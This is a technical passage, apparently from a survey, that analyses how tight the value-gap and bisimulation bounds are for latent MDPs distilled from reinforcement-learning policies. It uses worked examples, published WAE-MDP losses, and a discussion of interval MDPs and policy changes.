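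A trained world model removes this obstacle. A program can set it to any stored latent state, draw a thousand next states for the same action, encode them and compare their frequencies with the latent MDP's probabilities. Sampling noise makes the measured difference somewhat too high. The published experiments used environment simulators and did not do this.

The final guarantee is computed without the critics. After training, a program runs the latent policy in the simulator and estimates the same upper bound on L_P as for the VAE-MDP. The estimate is the average, over the steps, of one minus the probability that the latent MDP gave to the code that came next. The WAE-MDP work used a margin of error of 0.01 and 95.5% confidence. By the sample-size formula from the VAE-MDP work, about 22,400 steps are enough to reach these levels if they are drawn from the stationary distribution. A badly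 trained critic can produce a worse latent MDP, but the estimate still bounds that model's L_P with the same margin of error and confidence.

The objection may still be right about the quality of the abstractions. The measured losses don't settle the matter, because the upper limit can be far from the true loss. From the initial state of the four-state chain, the exact transition function scores 1 − (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16) = 0.625, although its true loss is zero. The version with independent bits scores 0.84, against a true loss of 0.56. A model that always predicts the goal scores 0.5, better than the exact one, although it gives no probability to the unsafe states. All three scores are valid upper limits on the true losses, but choosing the model with the lowest score would mean choosing one that never predicts failure.

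This is also a reason to use critics instead of minimizing the sample average directly, which would be simpler but would push the transition function towards predicting only the most likely outcome. A well-trained critic estimates L_P itself, which is lowest for the correct probabilities. To find out how much a critic's errors matter, one could train WAE-MDPs on small models written in PRISM's language, where the true distances can be computed, and compare the critics' estimates with those distances.

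Hudák and colleagues make two further criticisms unrelated to the Wasserstein distance. First, apart from occasional random restarts, the training data come only from the policy being distilled, so the model is most accurate in the regions that policy visits most. Second, the experiments cover only standard control tasks, which are difficult because their states are continuous, not because their dynamics are unpredictable. None of the WAE-MDP's published tests resemble the PRISM models on which Hudák and colleagues' own prototype struggled, where the available actions often changed from state to state.

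## How do the Lipschitz bounds limit the gap between abstract and original values?

VAE-MDP and WAE-MDP training both aim for a small reward loss and a small transition loss, because these losses limit the value gap. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) proved the basic bound for latent spaces made of real vectors. When Delgrange and colleagues introduced the VAE-MDP, they adapted the bound to finite latent MDPs and added labels and discounted reachability. They used an environment simulator as the original model, but their proofs also apply to a trained world model.

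### Reward loss and transition loss

Both losses compare one step in the two models. Let R and P be the reward and transition functions of the original model, and R̄ and P̄ those of the latent MDP. For an original state s and an action a, the losses are

L_R(s, a) = |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|,

L_P(s, a) = W(φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a)).

φP is the distribution over abstract states that results from taking the step in the original model and mapping the next state to its code with φ. W is the Wasserstein distance.

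The global losses are the largest of these values over all states and actions. The local losses, written L_R and L_P without arguments, are averages over the states and actions that a policy visits in the long run. Global losses give stronger guarantees, but nobody can measure them by sampling a continuous space, since one unvisited state could have a large error. Gelada and colleagues point to games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent rarely reaches most of the state space. Gradient descent can minimize the local losses.

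A DeepMDP is a latent model with continuous states, trained to minimize these losses. Gelada and colleagues wanted good representations for reinforcement learning, not verification. In a synthetic environment with high-dimensional observations, their model recovered the simple underlying structure. On Atari games, adding the losses to a standard agent's training improved its scores considerably. They assumed deterministic transitions in these experiments to avoid estimating Wasserstein distances. The transition loss is then the distance between the predicted and actual next latent vectors.

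### Lipschitz constants

A small transition loss means the latent MDP puts its probability close to the right codes. This helps only if nearby codes have similar values. A function is K-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than K times the distance between its inputs, so K limits its slope.

For a fixed latent policy, K_R and K_P are the Lipschitz constants of the latent reward and transition functions. If two abstract states are a distance d apart, their expected rewards differ by at most K_R·d, and the Wasserstein distance between their next-state distributions is at most K_P·d. The distributions move closer together at each step if K_P is below 1, but can move apart if it is above 1.

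The bound on the value gap needs a third constant, K_V, which limits how fast the latent value function V̄ changes. It follows from the other two. The values of two abstract states at distance d differ by at most K_R·d from the immediate reward, plus γ times the difference that remains one step later, which is at most K_V·K_P·d. So K_V can be any number that satisfies K_V = K_R + γK_P·K_V, which gives

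K_V = K_R / (1 − γK_P).

The bound requires K_P to be below 1/γ. With γ = 0.9 and K_P = 1.2, differences between states could grow by 8% per step even after discounting, so the formula gives no limit. Gelada and colleagues call this condition relatively strong, but it is unnecessary when every episode ends within a fixed number of steps.

The policy also affects the constants. If it brakes at one code and accelerates at a nearby one, K_P can be large even though each action alone has smooth effects. The task itself can also make values change abruptly. In Pong, an example from Gelada and colleagues, two almost identical frames can have very different values because the paddle reaches the ball in one and just misses it in the other. In a deterministic game the value jumps at that point, and random noise in the controls turns the jump into a steep slope. The value changes in the same way around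 the last point where a robot can still brake in time.

### Deriving the bound

Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then following the latent policy, and let V(s) be the average of Q over the policy's actions. With bars for the latent MDP, s′ for the original model's next state and z′ for the latent MDP's next abstract state, the two values are

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],

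Q̄(φ(s), a) = R̄(φ(s), a) + γE[V̄(z′)].

Subtracting them gives a difference in rewards, which is at most L_R(s, a), and γ times a difference between two expected future values. That second difference mixes two sources of error, because both the value functions and the distributions differ. Adding and subtracting V̄(φ(s′)), the latent value of the code that the original model really reaches, separates them:

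E[V(s′)] − E[V̄(z′)] = E[V(s′) − V̄(φ(s′))] + (E[V̄(φ(s′))] − E[V̄(z′)]).

The first term on the right is the value gap one step later. The second is the difference between the averages of V̄ under two distributions, φP and P̄. Moving probability a distance d changes the average of V̄ by at most K_V·d per unit moved, so the second term is at most K_V·L_P(s, a).

Now average over the states and actions that the policy visits in the original model, and call the average absolute gap Δ. If s follows the stationary distribution, so does s′, and the average gap one step later is therefore at most Δ as well. This gives

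Δ ≤ L_R + γΔ + γK_V·L_P,

and moving γΔ to the left side gives the bound

Δ ≤ (L_R + γK_V·L_P) / (1 − γ).

The bound divides by 1 − γ because errors accumulate over time. Each step adds an error of at most L_R + γK_V·L_P, the discount multiplies the error at step t by γᵗ, and the sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ). This factor is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The transition term can grow faster because K_V contains a similar fraction. If K_P is 1, then K_V is K_R/(1 − γ), and the transition term becomes γK_R·L_P/(1 − γ)².

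With global losses, the same steps bound the largest gap instead of the average one. The argument then doesn't need a stationary distribution, and the bound holds for every state and action.

### What changes in a finite latent MDP

For finite latent MDPs, Delgrange and colleagues set the distance between any two different abstract states to 1, so Wasserstein distance equals total variation distance. The Lipschitz constant K_R is then the largest difference in expected reward between any two abstract states, and the Lipschitz constant K_P is the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of any two abstract states.

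K_P therefore cannot exceed 1, so the condition K_P < 1/γ always holds. A program can compute both constants by comparing every pair of states, which means 130,816 pairs for 512 abstract states. For a continuous DeepMDP, the constants are properties of neural networks and are much harder to determine.

A cruder choice of K_V does not depend on K_R or K_P. If R* is the largest absolute reward in the latent MDP, no value exceeds R*/(1 − γ) in size, and Delgrange and colleagues set K_V to this number when it is smaller than K_R/(1 − γK_P). This is safe only if all the values have the same sign. A change in probabilities, measured by total variation distance, can shift an average by up to the difference between the highest and lowest values, which can be 2R*/(1 − γ) when rewards are positive in some states and negative in others. The safest choice is to compute V̄ first and set K_V to its maximum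 minus its minimum. This difference is never larger than K_R/(1 − γK_P), and the model checker has to compute V̄ anyway.

Discounted reachability needs no Lipschitz constants at all. Its value is 1 in every state with the target label and lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere, so K_V can be 1. Since φ preserves labels, the two models also agree exactly on which states count as reached, and there is no reward error. The bound becomes

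Δ ≤ γL_P / (1 − γ).

The same bound holds for "until" properties, such as reaching the goal without first entering an unsafe state. Two values between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative only when L_P is below (1 − γ)/γ, which is 0.11 at γ = 0.9 and 0.010 at γ = 0.99.

### An example that reaches the bound

These bounds are pessimistic for most models, but a simple example shows that the bound on rewards cannot be improved without further assumptions. Suppose the original model has a single safe state and earns a reward of 1/2 at every step. The latent MDP represents this model correctly, except that with probability 0.01 per step it moves to a second code, labelled "unsafe", with a reward of −1/2. The latent MDP never leaves that code, and φ never produces it. Hudák and colleagues considered this kind of unexplored code dangerous for model checking.

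The reward loss is zero and the transition loss is 0.01. At γ = 0.9, the value is 5 in the original model and 4.17 in the latent MDP, a gap of 0.83. The constants are K_R = 1, K_P = 0.99 and K_V = 1/(1 − 0.891) = 9.17, so the bound is 0.9 × 9.17 × 0.01/0.1 = 0.83, which exactly matches the true gap. Replacing K_V with the crude constant R*/(1 − γ) = 5 would give 0.45, which is below the true gap because the values have different signs.

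The discounted value of reaching "unsafe" is 0 in the original model and 0.083 in the latent MDP, just under the bound of 0.09. Without discounting, the latent MDP reaches the unsafe code with probability 1, while the original model never fails. So even with a transition loss of 0.01, the undiscounted failure probability can be off by 1, the largest possible error. The bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and this example shows that it has to become useless there.

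### Bisimulation distance

Bisimulation distance covers many reward functions or properties at once, while a value gap concerns only one. In the slide presentation *Distillation of RL Policies through Bisimilar Latent Models with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez define the distance as the largest difference in value between two states over all the discounted properties that a chosen logic can express. It measures how different the states are, whereas under exact bisimulation even a tiny numerical difference makes them count as different.

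Two bisimilar states can look different. Gelada and colleagues give the example of two frames of the game Asteroids that differ only in the asteroids' colours, which don't affect play, so the bisimulation distance between the frames is zero.

For a fixed policy, the distance also has a recursive definition. To compare original with abstract states, one treats the two models as separate parts of one large process. The version based on rewards satisfies

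d(x, y) = (1 − γ)|R(x) − R(y)| + γW_d(P(· | x), P(· | y)),

where W_d is the Wasserstein distance computed with d itself as the distance between next states. In the version based on labels, the distance is 1 if x and y have different labels, and otherwise γW_d.

Computing these distances in a continuous space is intractable, but the losses limit them. Gelada and colleagues proved a bound with global losses and speculated that a local version should exist. Delgrange and colleagues proved one for finite latent MDPs. The average distance between a visited state and its own code is at most

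L_R + γL_P·K_R / (1 − γK_P) for rewards, and

γL_P / (1 − γ) for labels.

Values differ by at most d/(1 − γ), so dividing the first bound by 1 − γ recovers the bound on the value gap. The second bound is the same as the reachability bound. A small enough transition loss therefore limits the error for every property in the logic, without a separate proof for each.

### Bounds for individual states

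All the local bounds so far are averages, and a user often wants to know about one state. If a state takes up a share ξ(s) of all visits, its gap contributes ξ(s) times its size to the average. The gap at s can therefore be at most Δ/ξ(s). For two states with the same code, the latent values are equal and cancel, so the original values differ by at most the sum of the two gaps:

|V(s₁) − V(s₂)| ≤ [(L_R + γK_V·L_P) / (1 − γ)] · (1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂)).

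For discounted reachability, γL_P/(1 − γ) replaces the first factor. Delgrange and colleagues use this result to argue that φ merges only states with similar values when the losses are small. The result supports that claim for states that the policy visits often. If the policy visits each of the two states once in 1,000 steps, the factor in round brackets is 2,000, so the bound can be loose even when the losses are small.

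In a continuous space, the bound doesn't limit the gap at any single state, because each vector has probability zero and 1/ξ(s) is infinite. For a region where the policy spends a share p of its time, the argument still limits the average gap to at most Δ/p. This limit is loose for the moments before a rare collision, where p is very small.

The initial state matters most in practice, because a failure probability usually refers to a run from the start. In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) divide an environment into rooms, train a latent policy for each exit of each room, and let a planner choose between these policies. They needed a bound for the initial state because the planner requires each policy's chance of success from the moment the agent enters the room.

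They assume that every episode ends in a reset state, after which a new one begins. If ξ(reset) is the share of time spent in that state, then 1/ξ(reset) is the mean episode length N. Their bound for the value at the start is

|V(start) − V̄(start)| ≤ L_P / (ξ(reset)(1 − γ)) = N·L_P / (1 − γ).

The factor N appears because the start of an episode makes up only 1/N of all steps, so the gap there could be N times the average. This argument gives an extra factor γ, which the published bound leaves out. With episodes of 200 steps and γ = 0.99, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would require a transition loss of 0.0000005.

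The factor N comes from measuring the loss under the stationary distribution. Following the derivation forward from the initial state, without averaging over all states, gives

|V(start) − V̄(start)| ≤ γL_P(γ) / (1 − γ),

where L_P(γ) averages the loss over runs from the start and gives step t a weight proportional to γᵗ. This needs no factor N, but the loss has to be measured with those weights, and it has to be measured again for every other starting state.

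### The bounds on the two-cell chain

The earlier two-cell chain is small enough to compare these bounds with the actual gap. In its finite model, cells A and B each have a 1/2 chance of staying and a 1/2 chance of moving on. The table shows the discounted reachability of F at γ = 0.9.

| Original state | Share of time | Next cell, original | Next cell, finite model | L_P at this state | Original value | Latent value | Gap |
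| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (cell A) | 1/6 | A | A or B | 1/2 | 0.656 | 0.669 | 0.013 |
| 0.25 (cell A) | 1/6 | B | A or B | 1/2 | 0.729 | 0.669 | 0.060 |
| 0.5 (cell B) | 1/6 | B | B or F | 1/2 | 0.810 | 0.818 | 0.008 |
| 0.75 (cell B) | 1/6 | F | B or F | 1/2 | 0.900 | 0.818 | 0.082 |
| F | 1/3 | F or A | F or A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The transition loss is 4 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/3. The bound on the average reachability gap is therefore 0.9 × (1/3)/0.1 = 3.0, which is useless because the gap cannot exceed 1. The true average gap is 0.027, about 110 times smaller than the bound.

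To apply the bound to rewards, suppose the process earns 1/2 in F and 0 elsewhere. The finite model has the same rewards, so L_R is zero and K_R is 1/2. The next-cell distributions of any two of the three abstract states share half their probability, so K_P is also 1/2. This gives K_V = 0.5/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.91. The crude constant is 0.5/0.1 = 5, which is valid here because no reward is negative.

| Quantity | Bound | True value |
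| --- | --- | --- |
| Average gap in discounted reachability | 3.0 | 0.027 |
| Average gap in return, crude K_V = 5 | 15 | 0.069 |
| Average gap in return, K_V = 0.91 | 2.7 | 0.069 |
| Average gap in return, K_V from the computed latent values (0.66) | 2.0 | 0.069 |
| Difference in reachability between 0 and 0.25, which share a code | 36 | 0.073 |
| Reachability gap at the start, from the stationary average | 18 | 0.013 |
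| Reachability gap at the start, from discounted runs | 1.5 | 0.013 |
| Average bisimulation distance based on labels | 3.0 | 0.64 |

The better K_V makes the return bound more than five times smaller. The new bound of 2.7 is below the highest possible return of 5, but it is still about 40 times the true gap. Much of the difference comes from errors that cancel. At 0 the finite model moves on to B too early, and at 0.25 it stays in A too long. A pass through A includes both errors, and their effects on the value have opposite signs. The derivation adds the absolute values of these effects, so the bound doesn't account for the cancellation.

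The last row shows that the bounds are looser for some properties than for others. The finite model gives nearly the right value for discounted reachability but gets timing quite wrong, since it assigns a probability of 1/4 to a failure within two steps of the start, which cannot happen. The bisimulation distance includes such timing properties, and its true average is 0.64, so a bound that applies to all of them cannot be as small as 0.027.

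### What the bounds assume

Delgrange and colleagues assume that the original model is ergodic, rewards are bounded and the map φ preserves labels. The derivation uses ergodicity to show that the next state has the same long-run distribution as the current one. Without ergodicity, the guarantees apply only inside the sets of states that the process eventually enters and never leaves.

The bounds also apply to one fixed latent policy, which runs in both models. K_R and K_P depend on this policy, and the local losses are averages over the states it visits in the original model. A loss measured under another policy cannot be used in the local bound, even if the latent MDP stays the same.

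The derivation does not assume that the merged process, the sequence of codes φ(s₀), φ(s₁), φ(s₂), …, is Markov. It uses one equation for Q in the original model, which is Markov in its full states, and one for Q̄ in the latent MDP, which is Markov by construction.

The information lost by merging states shows up in the transition loss instead. In cell A, state 0 always leads to A and state 0.25 always leads to B, but the latent MDP can have only one distribution for both. If it stays in A with probability p, its error is 1 − p at the first state and p at the second, so the average is 1/2 for any p. Only a different φ can reduce this part of the loss, however much data is available.

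This also helps explain why the bound of 3.0 is so far above 0.027. A latent MDP that never left A or B would have the same transition loss of 1/3. It would give failure a probability of zero from every safe state, and its average reachability gap would be 0.52. The bound depends only on γ and L_P, so it must hold for both that model and the one with the correct average probabilities.

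## How tight are the bounds in practice?

On the two-cell chain, the bound on the average gap in discounted reachability was about 110 times the true gap. For the published experiments on control tasks, the measured transition losses and γ = 0.99 give even larger bounds, from 13 to 64, although two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

### Estimating the losses from a run

To estimate the losses, a program runs the latent policy in the original model for T steps and compares each step with the latent MDP's prediction. Delgrange and colleagues use the averages

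L̂_R = (1/T) Σ |r_t − R̄(φ(s_t), a_t)|,

L̂_P = (1/T) Σ [1 − P̄(φ(s_{t+1}) | φ(s_t), a_t)].

L̂_R averages the difference between the reward received and the reward predicted, and L̂_P is the estimated upper bound on L_P from the VAE-MDP and WAE-MDP experiments. Each step contributes a number between 0 and 1 to each average, so Hoeffding's inequality applies if the steps are independent. With probability at least 1 − δ, both estimates are then within ε of their long-run values after

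T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²)

steps. This is a PAC bound ("probably approximately correct"). The 4 appears because there are two estimates and each can be too high or too low. The VAE-MDP experiments used ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, which requires about 33,400 steps. Making δ ten times smaller takes only a third more steps.

An error in the loss grows when it enters the bound. At γ = 0.99, the reachability bound multiplies L_P by 99, so an error of 0.01 in the loss becomes an error of 0.99 in the bound. To keep the error in the bound on the value gap below ε, the run needs

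T ≥ ln(4/δ) · (1 + γK_V)² / (2ε²(1 − γ)²)

steps. For the same ε and δ at γ = 0.99, that is at least 330 million steps, and 1.3 billion if K_V is 1. A simulator that computes 10,000 steps per second could produce 330 million in about nine hours. A real robot that makes ten decisions per second would need more than a year.

### Dependence between consecutive steps

Consecutive steps of a run are not independent, because each starts where the previous one ended. In their proof, Delgrange and colleagues argue that the process is ergodic, so one can treat each transition as an independent draw from the stationary distribution "in the limit". They then apply Hoeffding's inequality without correcting for dependence. Ergodicity guarantees that the average converges to the right value, but not that it converges as quickly as an average of independent draws.

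Correlation between steps can make the estimated loss much less precise. Suppose a robot moves between two halves of a building, and each visit to a half lasts 1,000 steps on average. The latent MDP is exact in one half and has a loss of 0.5 in the other. A run of 33,400 steps then contains only about 33 visits, so the standard error of the estimated loss is about 0.04, compared with 0.0014 if the steps were independent.

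Some inequalities correct for this dependence, but they require an upper bound on how long the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting state, which is rarely known for a learned or unknown environment. A program can instead collect independent samples by starting each run from the initial state, stopping after each step with probability 1 − γ, and keeping only the last transition. These samples estimate the version of the loss that appears in the bound for the initial state, which weights step t in proportion to γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, each sample takes 100 steps on average, so 33,400 samples take about 3.3 million steps.

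### The published losses in the bound

The table inserts the WAE-MDP's measured losses into the reachability bound γL_P/(1 − γ) at γ = 0.99, the discount factor used for verification.

| Task | Estimated upper bound on L_P | Bound on the average reachability gap | Failure value computed in the latent MDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0 |
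| Acrobot | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

None of these bounds limits the error in the failure values. CartPole's bound allows the true value to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A bound of 0.1 would require a transition loss of about 0.001. LunarLander's measured loss is 130 times larger than that, and Acrobot's is more than 600 times larger.

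In the appendix to the WAE-MDP paper, Delgrange and colleagues write that the bisimulation guarantees mean that reachability probabilities in the two models are close. This would follow if the losses were small enough, but the measured losses are far too large. The probabilities may still be close, but showing this would take other evidence.

### Measured return gaps

The best evidence of this kind in the WAE-MDP experiments is the comparison of discounted returns in the simulator and in the latent MDP. The bound on the gap between these returns also depends on K_V. The table assumes K_V is 1, although values can range from −50 to 50, so the real bounds are probably larger.

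| Task | Bound on the average return gap if K_V = 1 | Measured return gap at the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 40.1 | 3.71 |
| MountainCar | 39.3 | 2.84 |
| Acrobot | 67.8 | 2.22 |
| LunarLander | 15.1 | 0.04 |
| Pendulum | 56.1 | 4.33 |

The measured gaps are 10 to 400 times smaller than the bounds, though the comparison is rough because the bounds apply to an average over visited states. For Acrobot and LunarLander, the reward loss alone, divided by 1 − γ, is larger than the measured gap. The latent MDPs therefore predict returns much better than the bounds guarantee. The gaps fell quickly during training and then settled.

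A small return gap doesn't imply an accurate failure probability. Suppose a crash reduces the discounted return by 5, and the latent MDP puts the discounted probability of crashing at 0.07 instead of the true 0.17. This error changes the return by only 0.5, smaller than four of the five measured gaps. The same error could also be present in LunarLander, where the gap is only 0.04, if an error in the predicted rewards cancelled it. For each task, the researchers chose the policy with the best trade-off between performance and losses, so the measured policies were not typical.

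### Where the looseness comes from

For the two-cell chain, we can calculate how much each simplification contributes to the bound. The table starts with the bound a program would obtain from a long run, then removes one simplification at a time. All values are for discounted reachability at γ = 0.9, averaged over the states the process visits.

| Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Bound with the estimated loss of 1/2 | 4.5 |
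| Bound with the exact transition loss of 1/3 | 3.0 |
| Bound with each error weighted by its effect on the latent value | 0.50 |
| The same, adding up errors only until the first failure | 0.12 |
| True average gap | 0.027 |

As with the fast robot, the estimated loss is too high because it counts randomness as error. In the failure state F, the true loss is zero, but the model gives each outcome a probability of 1/2, so the estimator records an error of 1/2 whichever one occurs. Because the process spends a third of its time in F, this raises the estimate from 1/3 to 1/2. Delgrange and colleagues note this sensitivity to the entropy of the latent MDP and expect the true loss to be lower than the estimate in many cases. Random rewards have the same effect. If a reward is −1/2 or 1/2 with equal probability and the latent MDP correctly predicts an average of 0, the estimated reward loss is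 1/2.

The estimator is exact if the original model always moves to the same next code from a given state and action. The standard control tasks have almost deterministic dynamics apart from their random starting states, so the estimator's bias probably explains little of their measured losses. One exception is the artificial reset state that the researchers added between episodes. In the WAE-MDP training setup, the process stays there for three steps on average, with a probability of 1/4 of leaving at each step. Even if the latent MDP has learned this probability exactly, each of those steps adds 0.375 to the sum of errors. With episodes of 200 steps, this would raise the estimated loss by about 0.006 and the bound at γ = 0.99 by more than 0.5.

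Total variation distance also makes the bound larger, because it treats two cells as completely different even when their values are close. In the finite model of the chain, cell A has a value of 0.669 and cell B 0.818, so predicting B instead of A changes the value by only 0.149. The third row of the table replaces total variation distance with the difference between the latent value of the next cell and the expected value under the finite model, which is 0.074 in A and 0.091 in B. The model checker has already computed the latent values, so a program can calculate this difference, but it needs several next states from the same original state if the dynamics are random. The improvement could be greater in a model with thousands of small cells, where a step that ends just across a boundary often reaches a cell with almost the same value.

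At γ = 0.9, the factor 1/(1 − γ) allows for ten steps of errors, but the chain fails within four steps, and later errors cannot affect the result. The remaining looseness, a factor of about four, comes from adding the sizes of errors that have opposite signs and partly cancel.

### Shorter horizons and smaller discount factors

One response is to ask only about short periods. For a property that is settled by the end of an episode, such as whether the robot collides before a reset, the bound can do without a discount. At each step, the gap is at most the transition loss at that step plus the expected gap one step later. At the end of the episode the gap is zero, because the two models agree on the labels. If every episode ends, the gap in the plain failure probability at the start is therefore at most

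E[L_P(s₀, a₀) + L_P(s₁, a₁) + … + L_P(s_{τ−1}, a_{τ−1})],

where τ is the length of the episode in the original model. If the average loss is the same throughout, this is the mean episode length times the loss. A bound of 0.1 then needs a loss of 0.01 for episodes of ten steps, or 0.0005 for episodes of 200. With the published losses, the bound stays below 1 for at most seven steps in LunarLander, two in CartPole and MountainCar, and one in Acrobot and Pendulum. Splitting a task into rooms, with a separate policy for each, shortens the episodes but would not be enough at these losses.

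Lowering γ does not help much either. At γ = 0.9, the five reachability bounds range from 1.2 to 5.8, still too large to be informative. LunarLander's bound falls to 0.1 only at γ = 0.43, where a failure ten steps away has a weight of about 0.0002. The bound would then be small mainly because later events barely count toward the property.

Dependence on the horizon also appears in recent work on other kinds of abstraction. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) studies hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which each action of the abstract model stands for a whole sequence of original actions. It proves that the abstract model overestimates a policy's value by at most

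α/(1 − γ)² + β|S̄| / ((1 − γ)²(1 − γ̄)).

Here α and β are tolerances for the mismatch between the original behavior and the abstract model, |S̄| is the number of abstract states, and γ̄ is the abstract model's discount factor. The bound applies to individual states rather than to an average. But at γ = 0.99, an α of 0.001 adds 10 to the bound, and the second term grows with the number of abstract states.

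### Why averages say little about rare failures

A latent MDP can have a transition loss of only 0.001 and still miss every collision. Suppose an agent collides in a fifth of its 200-step episodes, so it spends about one step in 1,000 in the last state before a collision. If the latent MDP gives those collisions a probability of zero and is correct everywhere else, its transition loss is about 0.001, and the reachability bound at γ = 0.99 is about 0.1. The bound is valid because it limits an average of discounted values, but a model checker would report that the agent never collides.

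Rarer failures have even less effect on the loss. If the agent collides in one episode out of 1,000, the last state before a collision accounts for one step in 200,000. Missing every collision then adds 0.000005 to the loss, which is 2,000 times smaller than the statistical error of 0.01 allowed in the experiments. A run of 33,400 steps also has an 85% chance of containing no state that immediately precedes a collision.

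One remedy is to estimate the loss separately near possible failures. A program can start many short runs there if it can set the simulator or the world model to any chosen state. The bound for a whole episode also depends on how often ordinary episodes enter the region, because each region contributes its average loss multiplied by the expected number of steps spent there. For the agent that collides in a fifth of its episodes, the last state before a collision has a loss of 1 and an expected 0.2 visits per episode, so it contributes 0.2 to the bound, which is equal to the error in the computed collision probability.

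Delgrange calls current estimators of abstraction error "conservative and often static", because they assume a fixed distribution of data or a fully explored state space. He gives the example of a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. Its world model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, but its training data does not include the forklifts there. He proposes estimating the error locally, updating it as the robot collects data, and marking the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough evidence. This is a research proposal without experiments to test the idea.

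### Measuring a failure gap directly

A program can also measure the gap in a failure value directly, as the researchers did for returns. It runs the latent policy from the initial state for many episodes. For each episode, it records γᵗ if the first failure comes at step t, or 0 if there is no failure. The average estimates the discounted failure value in the original model. Recording 1 instead of γᵗ gives an estimate of the plain failure probability.

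By Hoeffding's inequality, about 30,000 episodes put this average within 0.01 of the true value with 99.5% confidence. At 200 steps per episode, that is 6 million steps, compared with the 330 million needed to estimate the theoretical bound with the same error. The average also estimates the gap itself instead of an upper limit on it. Separate episodes are independent, which avoids the problem with consecutive steps. For a failure value as small as CartPole's 0.032, the standard error would be at most about 0.001.

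The latent values can show where the gap comes from. At each step t, the program takes the latent value of the next code, subtracts the next latent value expected under the finite model, and multiplies the difference by γᵗ⁺¹. The sum of these signed errors over a run, averaged over runs, is exactly the true value minus the latent value at the start. On the two-cell chain, the four errors are −0.067, 0.060, −0.066 and 0.060. They add up to −0.013, which matches the true value being 0.013 lower than the latent one. The estimate also tends to vary less between runs if the latent MDP is fairly accurate.

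Direct testing still takes many episodes when failures are very rare. If 30,000 episodes contain no failures, the failure probability is below about 0.0001 with 95% confidence, but a safety requirement may be much stricter. Each test also covers only one policy, one starting point and one property. Direct testing is most useful for checking a few properties before one relies on the model for others, though agreement on those few does not prove that the model is right about the rest.

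### Interval MDPs

An interval MDP keeps the uncertainty about each transition separate instead of averaging it into one loss. Its bounds on the failure probability always lie between 0 and 1, and confusing two codes affects them only as much as the codes' values differ. A poorly known transition into an unsafe state raises the upper bound even if the policy rarely reaches it.

Sampling error is one of two kinds of uncertainty that the intervals have to account for. CartPole's latent MDP has 524,288 possible transitions, and a run of 200,000 steps provides about 195 observations per state-action pair. If all the intervals are to hold together with 95% confidence, the upper limit on the probability of a transition that never occurred in those 195 observations is still about 0.08. If a transition to an unsafe state has that probability at every step, the probability of failure within 100 steps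 is close to 1. Knowing which transitions are physically impossible, or collecting more data where the limits matter most, would tighten the bounds.

The other kind comes from merging states, and more data from the same policy does not remove it. In each cell of the two-cell chain, the probability of staying is 1 from one state and 0 from the other, so an interval that covers both must run from 0 to 1. The resulting interval for discounted reachability from the start, at γ = 0.9, is 0 to 0.81, which includes the true value of 0.656 but is very wide. An interval based only on transition counts would shrink around 1/2, which is wrong for both states. Splitting each cell in two makes the intervals exact, so wide intervals can show where an abstraction needs smaller cells.

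*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) generalizes this idea. It gives transitions an ambiguity set, which is a set of possible probability distributions, and builds these sets so that the abstract model satisfies a simulation relation with the original system. Under this relation, each abstract action has a matching control input in every original state that the abstract state represents, and the transition probabilities are related closely enough for results to transfer. Any policy for the abstract model can then run in the original system, and its computed probability of meeting the specification is a lower bound on the probability in the original system.

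The method also assigns labels cautiously. An abstract state has a label such as "unsafe" only if all its original states have it, and a separate "not unsafe" label only if none of them do. An abstract state that includes both kinds gets neither label, so the method does not need φ to preserve labels. The guarantee depends on building ambiguity sets that satisfy the relation, which the paper identifies as the main challenge. If the sets have to be very large, the lower bound may be so close to zero that it would still be correct but give little information about whether the system is safe.

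## Do the guarantees survive when the policy changes?

Delgrange and colleagues note in the WAE-MDP work that the bisimulation guarantees hold only for the distilled policy. But to find the highest or lowest failure probability, the model checker searches every policy in the latent MDP, and the policy it finds may rely on transitions that the data barely cover.

### A rarely tried action

Suppose a robot can travel from a junction to its dock through a corridor or a shortcut. A trip ends in a collision with probability 0.02 in the corridor and 0.5 in the shortcut. Each trip takes one step, and another step returns the robot to the junction. The policy that gathers the data takes the shortcut on one trip in 1,000.

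In 4,000 trips, the robot uses the shortcut about four times. The probability that four such trips all succeed is 1/16. If they do, the latent MDP gives the shortcut a collision probability of zero. The table covers this case and takes the latent MDP to be accurate for the corridor.

| Collision probability per trip | Original model | Latent MDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy that gathered the data | 0.0205 | 0.0200 |
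| Lowest over all policies | 0.02 | 0 |
| Highest over all policies | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Always taking the shortcut | 0.5 | 0 |

The robot spends half its steps at the junction, so the transition loss is 1/2 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.00025. At γ = 0.9, this limits the average gap in the discounted probability of colliding before docking to 0.00225. That limit is correct for the policy that gathered the data. The policy that is safest in the latent MDP always takes the shortcut. Its transition loss is 0.25, a thousand times larger, and its bound is 2.25. That bound would have been a warning, but measuring the loss used to calculate it requires running the new policy.

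Computing the highest probability instead of the lowest does not help. The result is 0.02, because the shortcut is not dangerous in the latent MDP. A worst-case query finds the worst policy within the model, so it does not account for errors in the model itself.

### Global losses

A global loss is the largest error over all original states and actions, so it limits the value gap for every latent policy. Because the limit holds for every policy, it also holds for the highest and lowest values. In the example, the global transition loss is 0.5, and no choice of policy can make it larger. But sampling can't establish this, since an estimate based only on the four successful trips would be zero.

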